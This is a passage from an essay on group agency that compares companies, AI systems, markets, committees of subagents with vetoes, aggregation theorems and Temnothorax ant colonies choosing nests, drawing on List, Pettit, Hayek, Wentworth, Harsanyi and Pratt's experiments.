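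List therefore proposes similar rules for companies and AI. Regulators should allow powerful organizations to work in high-stakes settings only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators should allow autonomous AI in such settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Insurance or other assets should cover any compensation. Where a system can't be a responsible agent, he suggests that its owners or operators might be liable for all the harm it does, even if they weren't at fault. He also thinks some AI systems might eventually hold limited legal rights, as companies do when they own property and make contracts.

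To make AI a moral agent, List considers programming moral rules into it or training it on many examples of good decisions. The rules would be easier to check but very hard to write completely, while a trained system might judge more like people do but would be harder to verify. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI asks too much, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability is a plausible way to close the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This second objection matters because a contract can settle who pays without showing that the payer deserves blame.

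List admits that no impossibility theorem supports the AI side of his comparison, but he thinks none is needed. A group's attitudes depend on those of its members, so someone might suppose that they are nothing more than the members' attitudes. A programmer, by contrast, only influences an AI system causally, much as parents influence a child. This argument works for a single program. But if an AI system consists of three models that each return yes-or-no judgements and a program that counts them, their majority judgements can contradict one another just as the judges' can, and the builder has to choose among the same ways of avoiding contradiction.

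Groups can also include both people and AI. At the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether such a group can be blameworthy. Under List's conditions, it might be, even if the AI isn't a moral agent, because the conditions apply to the group. For example, a hospital board that gave a diagnostic program one of its three votes could still review its decisions, admit a mistake and change its procedures.

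In 2021 List didn't claim that conversable AI existed. Language models can now discuss at length what they ought to do, but Pettit also requires commitments that guide later conduct. A company's announcement becomes its policy because the members have agreed to follow it. A model's statement that it will check with a user before spending money may have no effect after the conversation ends. In a language agent, the program could save the statement to the memory file and consult it before every purchase, which would make the commitment work more like a company's.

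## A market in which prices carry the messages

A company can commit itself because its members have agreed to act on what it announces, but a market has no spokesperson or votes. Its buyers and sellers pursue their own aims and mostly never meet, yet the market can move scarce goods to where people need them as if someone had planned it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could draw up a central plan for an economy, because the facts it would need never exist in one place. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which of her machines is idle this week. Such facts change daily and don't show up in statistics, so a central board could not use them in time. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot. But they also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and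 he asked how little would be enough.

Hayek's answer was that people mostly need to know prices. In his example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. A cannery doesn't need to know which. The price rises, so the cannery buys less tin and perhaps packs some of its food in glass. Glass then becomes slightly more expensive, and a window maker who has never bought tin starts wasting less glass. Hayek compares such people to an engineer watching a few dials. He thinks they reach the solution that a single mind with all the information might have chosen, though he grants that real markets adjust imperfectly, and less well when prices are rigid.

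A price is a very narrow interface that hides the reasons for a shortage as thoroughly as Parnas's storage module hides its storage format. The market solves a problem that no trader could solve alone, so it counts as intelligent. But in Hayek's account it has no aims. The traders supply those, and only they know how much each aim matters to them. Unlike the parts of the route service, traders can also refuse a deal, haggle, and sign contracts about future deals, which affects whether they could come to act as one agent.

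### Pettit's dilemma

Pettit denies that a market is an agent, since nobody can reason with it or hold it to a promise. Someone might reply that its behaviour is enough evidence that it is one, because it saves tin as if it meant to. Pettit answers that if the aims and beliefs of individual people explain this pattern, we don't need to add another agent. If they don't, he argues, something must be making people fit the pattern regardless of their own reasons, which conflicts with our view of people as agents who act on their own beliefs and desires.

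In his example, traffic blocks an ambulance by closing every gap it heads for, as though the traffic wanted to stop it. If each driver is just trying to get home, the drivers' aims explain the blockage, and we don't need to suppose that the traffic has an aim of its own. If the cars kept blocking the ambulance while every driver was trying to let it through, we would have to suppose that something else was steering the cars, and a traffic jam is not enough evidence for that.

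The second half of the dilemma is convincing, but the first half seems to rule out too much. The aims and beliefs of employees also explain what a company does, and Pettit thinks companies can be agents. He could answer that employees reason about the company, as when one orders a part because the company has decided to replace it. A cannery can buy less tin without any view about what the market has decided. This difference is real, but it comes from Pettit's account of how people form a group agent, so the dilemma contributes less to the argument than it first appears to. A follower of Dennett could also say that explaining each purchase leaves out a pattern, since quite different buyers would have saved tin too.

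*Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, a post on the blog Hidden Agent, describes such patterns. When a government caps a price, queues form, quality falls and people pay bribes. When it bans a trade, goods travel through intermediaries. When a currency collapses, people trade in foreign money or in favours. The author thinks these changes look like a response by the market, but leaves open whether the market is an agent.

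These cases resemble Pettit's situational robustness, but it is hard to say what the market's goal is. If the goal is to give goods to the highest bidder, a queue is a failure, because it gives them to people with time to wait. If the goal is only that scarce goods go to somebody, nothing could count as a failure. The ordinary theory of supply and demand already predicts the queue. So describing the market as having a goal does badly on Bennett's test, because it groups no cases that this theory would treat separately.

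### Two parts with a veto each

A market might still have a single consistent ranking of outcomes, which people also associate with agents. According to a common argument, any system without one can be exploited through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Few people can reliably exploit a large financial market, so by this argument it should have a utility function, which represents such a ranking. If the argument worked, it would also count against Drexler's claim that a set of services need not maximize a utility function.

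A two-part system is enough to refute it. Parts A and B jointly hold one item and swap it for another only if neither vetoes the swap. They value three items as follows.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 |
| Improved X | 4 | 2 |

If the pair holds Y and someone offers X, B refuses. If it holds X and someone offers Y, A refuses. The pair therefore prefers neither item to the other, but it is not indifferent between them either. It prefers improved X to X, since both parts gain from that swap, so if it were indifferent between X and Y, it would also prefer improved X to Y. But when the pair holds Y, B vetoes improved X as well. Its preferences are incomplete, and no utility function over the three items describes them.

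Yet nobody can exploit the pair. Every swap it accepts makes at least one part better off and neither worse off, so no series of swaps can bring it back to its starting point with a loss. A trader with the same gap in her preferences might accept any swap between items she couldn't rank. She could then trade improved X for Y, and Y for plain X, and end up worse off. The pair avoids this because A vetoes the first swap, and the pair keeps what it has whenever it has no preference.

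In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses such cases to argue that committees are often better models of real systems than single maximizers. He describes a pizza committee in which one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. He argues that for any finite set of options, and any preferences that don't run in a circle, there is a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes that has exactly those preferences. Unlike the groups in the voting theorem, whose majorities contradict one another, this kind of committee never contradicts itself but leaves some options unranked.

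Incomplete preferences need not be a defect. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that an agent can compare every pair of options. He thought this assumption, called completeness, was perhaps the most questionable of their axioms, even as an ideal. A utility function can still be useful without it. A preferred option always gets a higher number, but a higher number doesn't guarantee a preference. For example, adding the two parts' values gives Y a total of 4 and improved X a total of 6, but the pair still won't swap Y for improved X.

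### When many buyers behave like one

According to Wentworth, a market resembles this committee because its behaviour depends on the distribution of wealth, which can't be inferred from prices. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* includes a trader called Alice whose utility function makes her spend twice as much on peppers as on mushrooms. Suppose Bob does the opposite, and peppers and mushrooms cost one euro each. If Alice has 90 euros and Bob has 30, they buy 70 peppers and 50 mushrooms between them. If Bob has the 90 euros and Alice has the 30, they buy 50 peppers and 70 mushrooms. Either basket costs 120 euros, so the pair could have afforded either one in both cases, but they chose differently even though prices and tastes were the same.

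In economics, a representative agent is a single imaginary buyer who would make the same choices as the whole population. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that such a buyer exists for every distribution of income only if everyone would spend an extra euro in the same way. Alice would spend about 67 cents of it on peppers and Bob about 33, so they don't meet this condition.

Fixing everyone's initial possessions doesn't solve the problem, because a change in prices also makes some people richer and others poorer. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that very little of the order in individual choices has to survive when those choices are added up. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) lists three properties that do survive. Total demand changes smoothly with prices, respects the total budget, and depends only on relative prices. Some group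 of buyers with ordinary tastes could produce any pattern of demand that has these properties, leaving aside prices very close to zero.

Even a representative that predicts every purchase may not show what people want. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b* while every person it represents prefers *b*. This can happen because economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, which don't show who gets what. By Dennett's standard the representative might be a useful fiction or even a real pattern, but a government that chose policies to match the representative's preferences could make everybody worse off.

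A newer result applies to the way economists usually build their models. They often assume that the representative has the same kind of utility function as the people it stands for. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show how rarely this is justified. One of their examples concerns people with constant relative risk aversion, meaning that each person is equally cautious about gambling a given fraction of a reward, whatever its size. If they share a reward *x*, person *i* has risk aversion *aᵢ*, and *λᵢ* is her weight in the group, then the group's risk aversion is

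Σ *λᵢaᵢx*^(−*aᵢ*) / Σ *λᵢx*^(−*aᵢ*).

If two equally weighted people have risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, the group's risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of 1 and about 0.24 for a reward of 100. The group becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, even though each person's risk aversion stays the same. The conditions are even stricter if people receive separate rewards instead of sharing one. A representative of the same kind then exists only if everyone's utility rises in a straight line with the reward, which means nobody minds risk.

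Jackson and Yariv's result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the shared-reward example, the weighted sum of the two people's utilities is still a utility function, though not one of the same family. The group could therefore act as a single maximizer, but with an attitude to risk unlike either person's. The pepper market has a deeper problem, because no fixed set of ordinary tastes explains both of its baskets.

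### Contracts made in advance

Avoiding exploitation is a weak standard, because a system can meet it by refusing every offer. The dialogue about Wentworth's claims gives a stricter standard. If a system won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, it should at least be willing to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it with an extra mushroom. A system that refuses both keeps what it has but misses a guaranteed gain.

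Four years after his first post, Wentworth changed his mind because of this kind of waste. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that parts with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that turn them into a single maximizer. Suppose A and B will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth +4 to A and −1 to B, and the other is the reverse. With vetoes, B blocks the first and A blocks the second, so both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5 on average. The pair then behaves like one agent that adds up the two values and accepts any offer with a positive total.

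In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two friends, John and David, must share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like the result. They can agree to drop these two vetoes, but if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, the deal leaves David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the contract random. John gives up his veto with one probability and David with another, and these probabilities are set so that the friends end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall change is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom.

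This method applies whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as with improved X, X and Y. If there is no such trio, the system's choices already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences containing such a trio are unstable. They present the argument as a sketch and point out several gaps: the parts may disagree about which offers are likely, bargaining over the terms may break down, and parts that consider only the next swap would have no reason to agree to any terms.

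The step from avoiding waste to having one complete ranking has another gap. In the example with two offers, the parts could keep their vetoes and apply them to whole plans. Both would approve a plan to accept either offer, since it gives each of them 1.5 instead of 0, and they wouldn't need to settle how much a gain for A counts against a loss for B. An observer who models the pair as maximizing a weighted sum could give A any share of the weight between 20 and 80 per cent and predict the same choices. If an unforeseen offer then arrived, worth +3 to A and −2 to B, the plan wouldn't cover it and B could veto it. So the parts act as one maximizer only in the situations that their plan covers.

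Timing also matters. Once the first offer has arrived, B knows that it is about to lose 1 and would like its veto back. The contract is worth signing only if B can't reopen it at that point. The parts must therefore be able to change the rules before they know who will gain, and unable to change them afterwards. A fixed protocol with permanent vetoes keeps them apart, but so may a protocol that anyone can renegotiate at any moment. (If A can pay B two units after the offer arrives, they need no prior contract, and much of what happens in markets is of this kind. It requires something that both parts value and A can hand over.)

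For AI services, this both supports and limits Drexler's case. Components that exchange only fixed types of message can't sign contracts, so they can't merge on their own. But Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer, evolution or a training process could adjust the parts' preferences beforehand, which would take the place of a contract. When the travel planner and the price predictor are trained jointly, they come to serve one objective much as if they had signed a contract, although neither negotiates anything.

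Economists can construct a representative agent in a complete market, where people can insure against everything, but no real market is close to complete. Wentworth and Lorell tease economists by asking why they aren't rich if there is no representative agent, since anyone who arranged the missing insurance contracts could charge a share of the gains. Part of the answer is surely that many of these contracts are impossible to write. People would have to insure one another against being born without talents or wealthy parents, and by the time they can sign, they already know how things turned out.

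### Harsanyi's weighted sum

If parts come to act as one, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi limits the preferences the whole can have. Suppose that every member's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, *U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *wₙuₙ* + *c*, where *c* is a constant. These conditions allow weights of zero or less. All the weights can be positive if the group also prefers any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none.

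A group that tries to be fair by maximizing the utility of its worst-off member shows why other formulas fail. Suppose it must choose between giving A and B 2 each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each member expects 2 either way and is indifferent, so the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. But the worst-off member gets 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the group prefers the certain option. Someone who cares about fairness may decide that the group is right and the condition is wrong.

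The theorem assumes that the group has complete and consistent preferences, so it does not prove that groups are agents. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the assumption of completeness for both members and group. The group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. The pair with vetoes is a simple example, since it makes a swap only if every choice of weights favours it. Equal weights favour improved X over Y by 6 to 4, but if B's values count four times as much as A's, Y leads by 13 to 12, so the pair stays with Y.

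A more serious difficulty arises if members have different beliefs. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) note, Harsanyi's work concerns risk, where the probabilities are given. Suppose instead that one trader thinks a closed tin mine has a 90 per cent chance of reopening, while another thinks the chance is 10 per cent. They bet ten euros on it, and each pays a broker one euro. Each expects to gain seven euros, so both want the bet. But together they lose two euros whatever happens to the mine. A single agent that valued both traders' money equally would refuse the bet, whatever it believed about the mine. Such bets are common in financial markets, where people often trade because they disagree.

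Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe earlier results showing that, in standard models, no group can respect all its members' unanimous preferences, have expected-utility preferences of its own, and avoid giving one member complete control. They restore Harsanyi's conclusion by requiring the group to respect unanimity only where members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. This is a reasonable way to design a committee but a less plausible description of a market, because the traders can place their bet without anyone's approval.

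### Agents made of agents

Harsanyi's theorem describes the members and the group in the same terms, but it doesn't explain when a group becomes an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the language model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit says nobody has a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He wants one in which parts and wholes are objects of the same type, which rules out a theory where agents vote and produce a contract. It should represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining agency at its employees' expense. For now, he relies on Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether it is useful at both levels.

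One reader of Kulveit's post suggested a toy model in which both parts can have intentions while the whole has none. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, we can explain each player's choice by a goal, such as outwitting an opponent who would foresee any fixed choice. We can't explain the pair's choice that way. Tossing two coins makes the four possible results equally likely, and a pair that preferred one of them could have chosen it directly. A pair with no preference would have had no reason to toss.

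Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, come closer to what Kulveit asked for. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent values each outcome at the logarithm of its probability. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of the training text. A weighted sum of these values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, corresponds to multiplying the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight: *P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ *Pᵢ*(*o*)^*βᵢ*. The weights *βᵢ* add up to one, and dividing by *Z* makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The result is a probability distribution, so the whole is the same type of object as its parts.

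A member gains from joining if its expected value is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Two agents might favour the same compromise but disagree about what is second best.

| | Compromise | A's second choice | B's second choice | Expected value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | |
| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
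| Multiplied, with equal weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

Multiplying makes the compromise more likely, because each agent almost rules out the other's second choice. A gains, and by symmetry so does B. Averaging makes both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit one member without harming another. They also prove that two agents with different beliefs can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. The group's probability then lies between theirs, so the group gives the more confident agent's favourite less probability than that agent does. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights makes this possible.

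Another of their theorems, which is relevant to companies and states, shows that a whole can gain from joining a larger group while one of its own parts loses. For instance, a firm might benefit from a merger that hurts its research department. Kulveit wanted a theory that could describe this kind of conflict between levels.

The model's main weakness is that it treats what an agent expects as what it wants. A trader can be sure that her shares will fall without wanting them to. Equating the two is more natural for a language model, which developers train to maximize log-probability, but the trained model need not have that as a goal. Lee and colleagues also show that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different component distributions, so finding such a split is no evidence that a system contains smaller agents. They also say that the components need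 not match anything identifiable inside a trained network.

Ngo has suggested a stricter standard elsewhere, according to *Notes on Compositional Agency*. He would count a part as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds to its position in the wider world in ways that advance its purposes. Hayek's traders meet this standard even if all they know about the tin shortage is the price. A component distribution might not, since it may be just a list of probabilities that gives the right answer when multiplied by the other distributions.

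## An ant colony choosing a nest

The workers in a colony of *Temnothorax* ants can't bargain over terms to pursue their own aims, as Hayek's traders can, but together they are good at choosing a home. These ants are so small that a colony of 50 to 200 can live inside a nutshell. When something ruins the nest, the whole colony has to move, and no ant directs it.

### How scouts recruit each other

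A minority of the workers organize the move. These scouts search for cavities and inspect the ones they find. They prefer dark interiors and small entrances, which are easier to defend. If a scout accepts a site, she waits, then returns to the old nest and leads one nestmate to the new site, a slow process called a tandem run. The follower also inspects the site and may start recruiting too. Scouts wait less before recruiting to a better site, as Pratt (2005) reported in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*. Once a scout meets enough nestmates at the site (the quorum), she stops leading ants there and starts carrying them, which is much faster. Most of the colony arrives this way, without having inspected any site.

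Suppose each ant at a good site brings one more ant every 10 minutes, each ant at a poor site brings one more every 20 minutes, and the quorum is 16. If one scout arrives at each site at the same time, after 40 minutes there are 16 ants at the good site and 4 at the poor one. The ants at the good site then start carrying their nestmates there, so the colony moves to the better site even if no ant has seen both.

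Each scout is a component with a narrow interface. She responds to the quality of a site, and to how often she meets nestmates there, by searching further, leading nestmates to the site or carrying them there. The rules are close to a fixed protocol, since a scout can't ask another why she likes a site or bargain for her support. Yet the colony can compare sites. Pratt found that it rejects a mediocre site when a good one is also available, but accepts the same kind of site when the alternative is worse.

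How much each ant has to do for this to work is less clear. According to *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, each ant only needs to accept sites that meet its own quality threshold and reject the rest. If ten scouts have thresholds from 1 to 10, a site of quality 7 satisfies seven of them and a site of quality 4 satisfies four, so the better site gets more recruiters. In simulations of this kind of system, described in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, larger groups make finer distinctions. A group can tell a 6 from a 7 only if at least one member accepts the 7 and rejects the 6, and a larger group is more likely to have such a member. These models show that simple rules could produce the colony's choices, though real ants may do more than the models require.

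### Decoys and too many options

If a colony has a consistent ranking of nests, adding a nest it doesn't want shouldn't change its preference between the others. People often fail this test. A shopper may be undecided between a light laptop with a poor battery and a heavy one with a good battery. If the shop adds a third laptop that is as light as the first but has an even worse battery, the first tends to look better. Psychologists call the third laptop a decoy. Honeybees and hummingbirds make similar mistakes when they choose between sources of nectar.

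Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested whether decoys affect an ant colony's choice of nest in a 2009 experiment, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. Nest A had a dark interior but a large entrance, while nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter inside. The decoys had no effect, although this one should have made B more popular if colonies chose as shoppers do.

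With only 26 colonies, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If colonies favour the two nests equally, anything from 8 to 18 choices of B would be consistent with chance. In a later study, *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested lone ants as well as whole colonies. The colonies were again consistent, but the lone ants were not. This kind of test can therefore detect inconsistency in ants, which makes the earlier result more convincing.

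Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one site, so she can't make the comparison that misleads a shopper. He thinks a decision-maker with limited capacity may do better with a "strategically limited set of information". The simulations of yes/no units fit this explanation, since an inferior third option changed some units' choices but not the choice of the whole.

The same division of labour helps when there are many options. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012), lone ants and colonies chose between two nests, one good and one poor, or among eight, four of each kind. Lone ants usually chose well between two nests. With eight, they picked a good nest 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, Science News reported. Colonies picked a good nest about 90 per cent of the time in both tests, according to Inside Science.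 Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, so adding more nests barely increased her work.

### When a lone ant does better

A colony doesn't always choose better than a lone ant. Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, offered ants a dark nest and another whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than lone ants did when the two were almost equally dark, but lone ants did better when the second nest was brightly lit. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that lone ants were right 90 per cent of the time on the easiest choices, compared with 80 per cent for colonies.

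Both results come from positive feedback, in which ants at a site bring more ants, who bring still more. Feedback turns a small difference in quality into a large difference in numbers, but it also amplifies a lucky start. In the example with a quorum of 16, suppose that four scouts find the poor site immediately and the first scout finds the good one 20 minutes later. After 40 minutes, the poor site has 16 ants and the good site has 4, so the colony moves to the poor site. Most of the ants there don't know that a better site exists. A lone ant that visits both sites easily notices a large difference between them.

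Decision times also suggest that colonies and lone ants choose differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) compared two models from research on vertebrates in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. In the tug-of-war model, the decision-maker weighs the options against each other, so two options take longer than one. In the sequential choice model, support for each option builds separately, and the decision-maker takes whichever option reaches a threshold first.

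A race between two nests speeds up the colony's decision on average. Suppose a colony offered only a good nest takes 60 or 100 minutes with equal probability, for an average of 80, and a colony offered only a poor nest takes 80 or 140, for an average of 110. If both nests are available, there are four equally likely combinations of times. The good nest wins in three of them, after 60, 60 and 100 minutes, and the poor nest wins in the other after 80, so the average decision takes 75 minutes. The poor nest's average time falls more than the good nest's when only wins are counted, because the poor nest wins only when it takes 80 minutes rather than 140.

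The colonies largely fit this model. They moved sooner when they had two nests to choose from, and the 18 per cent that chose the poor nest moved much sooner than colonies offered only that nest. Colonies that chose the good nest showed no clear difference, and the model predicts only a small one. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, as in a tug of war. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that, in another species, lone ants spent more time choosing between similar nests than between less similar ones, although a mistake between similar nests matters less. Colonies of that species decided faster when the nests were similar.

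These results complicate the idea that a colony's parts are simple. If a lone ant forgot each nest as soon as she left it, adding a second nest would often speed up her choice. For example, an ant who accepts a poor nest on one visit in five will need five visits on average if it is the only nest available. If half her visits are to a good nest that she accepts half the time, she will need about three. Since real lone ants became slower, they probably remember the nests and compare them. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010), in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, also point out that single workers can make decisions that the colony normally makes. The colony is consistent partly because its members rarely use this ability.

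They also affect what "inconsistent parts" means. Sasaki and colleagues note that workers rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do so. An ant that falls for a decoy in a laboratory is doing a task she rarely faces. In the colony, she typically has no preference between two nests because she has seen only one. So consistency belongs to the colony and not to the individual ants, but ants in their normal setting mostly lack a ranking of nests rather than having an inconsistent one.

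Honeybees looking for a home also signal against competing sites, which these ants may not do. Bee scouts advertise sites by dancing. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported that scouts committed to one site give "stop signals" to bees dancing for another, by butting them with the head and making a short beep. A dancer who receives enough of these signals stops dancing. In the researchers' model, this helps the swarm avoid deadlock between two equally good sites. *Temnothorax* ants can mark a site with a chemical that makes it less attractive, but researchers don't know whether they normally do this during a move. If they do, it didn't slow the colonies down in the timing experiment.

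### Is a consistent colony an agent?

Consistency in one kind of choice is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency. A machine that sorts coins by weight ranks any two coins the same way whatever else is in the tray, but it isn't an agent. People are agents even though decoys can sway their choices. The experiments are better evidence that the colony's preferences aren't copies of its members' than that the colony is an agent. The company that bought a safety guard likewise didn't simply share its owners' opinion of the guard.

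The colony's wider behaviour gives a stronger reason to call it an agent. It does fairly well by the standard of Pettit's kitchen robot: it finds a home in different places and by different routes, and can still do so after losing some scouts. Jonathan Bennett would still object that a single mechanism, recruitment with a quorum, explains all these moves, so "the colony wants a good nest" doesn't unite cases that would otherwise need separate mechanistic explanations. When an early discovery leads the colony to a bad nest, someone who knows the mechanism will even predict the outcome better than someone who relies on what the colony wants.

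But colonies do more than choose nests, and their other activities give reasons, independent of the decoy experiments, to consider them agents. Navas Zuloaga (2022), in *A Mathematical Study on the Emergence of Collective Differences from Individual Variation*, describes how colonies of social insects also gather food, defend themselves and divide up work, and says that natural selection acts on differences between colonies. These activities use different mechanisms but all help the colony survive and reproduce. A description of the colony's goals can therefore group cases that no single mechanism covers, as Bennett requires. The colony is also a much better candidate than a court under the biological account of Barandiaran and colleagues, because its workers feed the brood, the brood grows into new workers, and if either process stops for long, the other does too.

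Pettit would still require conversation before calling the colony an agent. His dilemma about markets relies partly on the worry that something might override the members' own reasons. This worry is serious for people but much less so for ants, because we have no firm view that a scout acts on considered reasons of her own. Evolution could simply have given her rules that serve the colony, and she could follow them without having the colony's goal and without anything overriding her judgement.

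Pettit's argument assumes members with minds and aims, which ants have to a much smaller degree, so it doesn't show that conversation is necessary for group agency in general. He could reasonably reply that he was writing about groups of people, and an ant that remembers two nests is not mindless. The failure of his argument here means that we can consider the behaviour of colonies as evidence, but it doesn't prove that they are agents.

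Another philosopher, Kirk Ludwig, rejects that evidence for a different reason. He argues that a group solves a problem only in the sense that each member intentionally contributes to the solution. Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, reply with an example from Edwin Hutchins's studies of navigation on US naval ships. Two people on deck measure the directions of landmarks, a third writes down the numbers, and a fourth draws lines on a chart to find the ship's position. They don't all need to know what the whole procedure is for. The ants are an even clearer counterexample, since there is little reason to think any scout intends to help the colony pick the best of eight nests. Ludwig is still right that solving a problem doesn't by itself make a group an agent, as the route service showed.

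### What the parts give up

In an essay in *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson, who studies evolution and learning, suggests a way to measure how much agency a whole has beyond that of its parts. His measure is how well the system resolves what he calls frustrations, which are conflicts that prevent all the parts from being satisfied at once. Resolving them well requires delayed gratification, which means passing up a short-term gain or putting up with short-term stress to reach a better state later.

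For example, suppose Anna and Ben use one file format, and Carla and Dan use another. Each pair exchanges three files a day. Anna also exchanges one file a day with Carla, and Ben exchanges one with Dan, and these need converting. If Carla changes format alone, she saves one conversion but causes three new ones with Dan. The same is true for each of the others, so nobody changes. If Carla and Dan both change, all the conversions disappear, but whoever changes first has to do more conversions until the other follows. A group that can get through this stage solves a problem that its members can't solve if each makes only changes that help immediately.

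Watson adds the condition that this ability should come from the system itself, not just from its parts or its designer. This can happen when the relations between the parts change through experience, without anyone rewarding the system as a whole for the change. If Dan has learned over the years that following Carla's changes saves trouble, the group can switch formats because of that relation, even if neither of them has a plan for all four people.

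This test is a useful addition to those of consistency and robustness because it examines what the organization of the parts contributes. The result for ants is mixed. Workers give up a great deal for their colony, since most of them raise brood that isn't their own. But they do this because natural selection has favoured colonies whose workers behave this way, not because the colony learned it. Nest choice involves little delayed gratification. A colony usually accepts the first site to reach a quorum, and the timing results show no sign that it waits for a better one. A stronger test would be whether colonies that had often found good nests late in a search learned to stay longer without a home.

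Experience can change which nests a colony prefers. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies chose among nests that differed only in entrance size, and another 28 chose among nests that differed only in brightness. In the first group, 10 colonies preferred a nest with a small entrance to one with a dark interior before this experience, and 17 did afterwards. The result fits Watson's proposal only if the learning changed how the ants affect one another. If each scout simply came to care more about entrances, the colony's new preference would come from changes inside its parts.

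The proposal also helps separate cooperation from agency. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) considers robots and other swarm members that sometimes act against their own interest to benefit the group, without knowing how their actions affect it. Kaminka shows that in some settings a designer can turn the group's goal into rewards that each member measures for itself, based on how quickly an encounter ended, how much working time the member gained, and its approximate effect on others. Each member then learns to increase its own reward. The swarm may cooperate very well, but much of the credit belongs to whoever found the right reward, so by Watson's standard this cooperation is weaker evidence that the swarm itself is an agent.

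### Boundaries like an animal's

People might resist calling a colony an agent simply because it doesn't look like one. Peck and Chemero think observers tend to look for agency in systems with boundaries and sizes like those of animals. They consider this a remnant of the older view that only humans can be agents. A colony has no skin, and its parts walk about separately. Yet Navas Zuloaga compares its workers to neurons, because both combine several inputs and send a signal when they reach a threshold. If the same number of components exchanged the same signals inside a single body, we would probably more readily say that the body had chosen a nest.

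Peck and Chemero support their view with examples from biology. Lynn Margulis argued that complex cells began as communities of simpler cells that became too dependent on one another to live apart. Michael Levin describes how the cells of an embryo coordinate to build a body, and suggests that all intelligence is collective. These examples are good evidence against ruling out a system as an agent because its parts were once independent or are still alive, but they don't show that every community of living things is an agent. Margulis also defended the idea that the whole Earth is a living system. Someone who accepts her account of cells can still ask what goals the Earth has and how it would pursue them if circumstances changed.

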